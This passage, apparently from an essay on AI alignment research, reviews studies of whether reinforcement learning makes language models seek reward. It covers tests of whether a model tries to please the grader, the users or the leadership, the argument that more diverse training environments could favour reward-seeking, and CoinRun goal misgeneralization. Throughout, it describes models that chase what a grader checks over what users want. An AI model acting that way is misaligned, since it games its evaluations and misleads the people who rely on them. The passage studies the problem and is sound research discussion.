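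To check the test, the team also trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The test mostly identified the right party, though the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. One negative result on a different model doesn't overturn the findings on o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

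### Could more variety make things worse?

The usual remedy for a proxy goal is to add situations in which it fails. A mathematical argument suggests that this could strengthen reward-seeking.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe how a habit spreads during training. The equation relates the change in how common a trait is to the trait's correlation with reproductive success, and in training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. In a small simulation, a trait that earned no reward itself became more common when it tended to accompany high-quality actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. A trait that never appeared could not spread. The model's habits before reinforcement learning therefore matter, and *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic,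 describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics among them.

*Physics of RL* applies similar reasoning to the number of environments and hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simplified model, the agent attempts each task either by thinking about what will earn reward or by using a skill specific to that environment. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and the agent improves faster at whichever approach it uses more. Part of what it learns in one environment carries over to others.

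Suppose a developer can run a million attempts. Each local skill gets up to 100,000 attempts of practice if they are spread over 10 environments, but at most 100 if they are spread over 10,000. A strategy that works everywhere can be practiced in all million attempts in either case. In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if there were enough environments. The number of environments required grew roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking was initially.

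Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis about diversity. If the hypothesis is right, a developer who adds thousands of environments to stop a model from always picking the first listing might end up with a model that looks for whatever the grader checks.

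This is a serious objection to treating wide coverage as safe in itself, but the evidence for it is still thin. Højmark and colleagues found a rise between earlier and later versions from one training run, but they didn't vary the number of environments, so their comparison doesn't test the hypothesis. *Physics of RL* assumes that thinking about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. It calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic, and proposes experiments to check them.

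The simplified model also leaves out general strategies that developers want. A commenter on the essay points out that arithmetic probably generalizes well without being reward-seeking, and the same could be true of carrying out the user's instructions. More varied environments would then favour both reward-seeking and instruction-following over narrow tricks. Reward-seeking would have an advantage over instruction-following mainly where the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for, so adding environments with unreliable graders would be riskier than adding the same number with reliable ones.

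Some evidence suggests that training can spread good habits too. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded a 20-billion-parameter model for traits such as truthfulness. The model improved in subject areas left out of training and on separate tests of alignment. Results with other models were much weaker. Even the successful result doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that tries to please graders could also do well on a test of truthfulness.

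The objection applies less to filling a known gap in coverage. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the failures without adding a new game or changing what earned the reward. A developer can make a particular proxy fail in a larger share of levels without changing the number of environments.

### Learning from levels without a reward

Sometimes a developer can obtain levels that separate two goals but can't provide a reward in them. Armstrong and colleagues built ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a corrected CoinRun agent, for this situation. It trained with rewards on the usual levels and also had access, without reward information, to levels with the coin in other places. In tests it reached the coin about 13 percentage points more often than the ordinary agent.

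Levels without a reward can still show that the coin and the end wall, which always appeared together in training, are separate things. However, the ACE result is self-reported and the method is proprietary, so it is hard to judge how well the method would work outside CoinRun. The method also relies on the levels looking different under the two goals. Ordinary tasks without grades would not help a model distinguish doing what the user wants from doing what a grader would reward.
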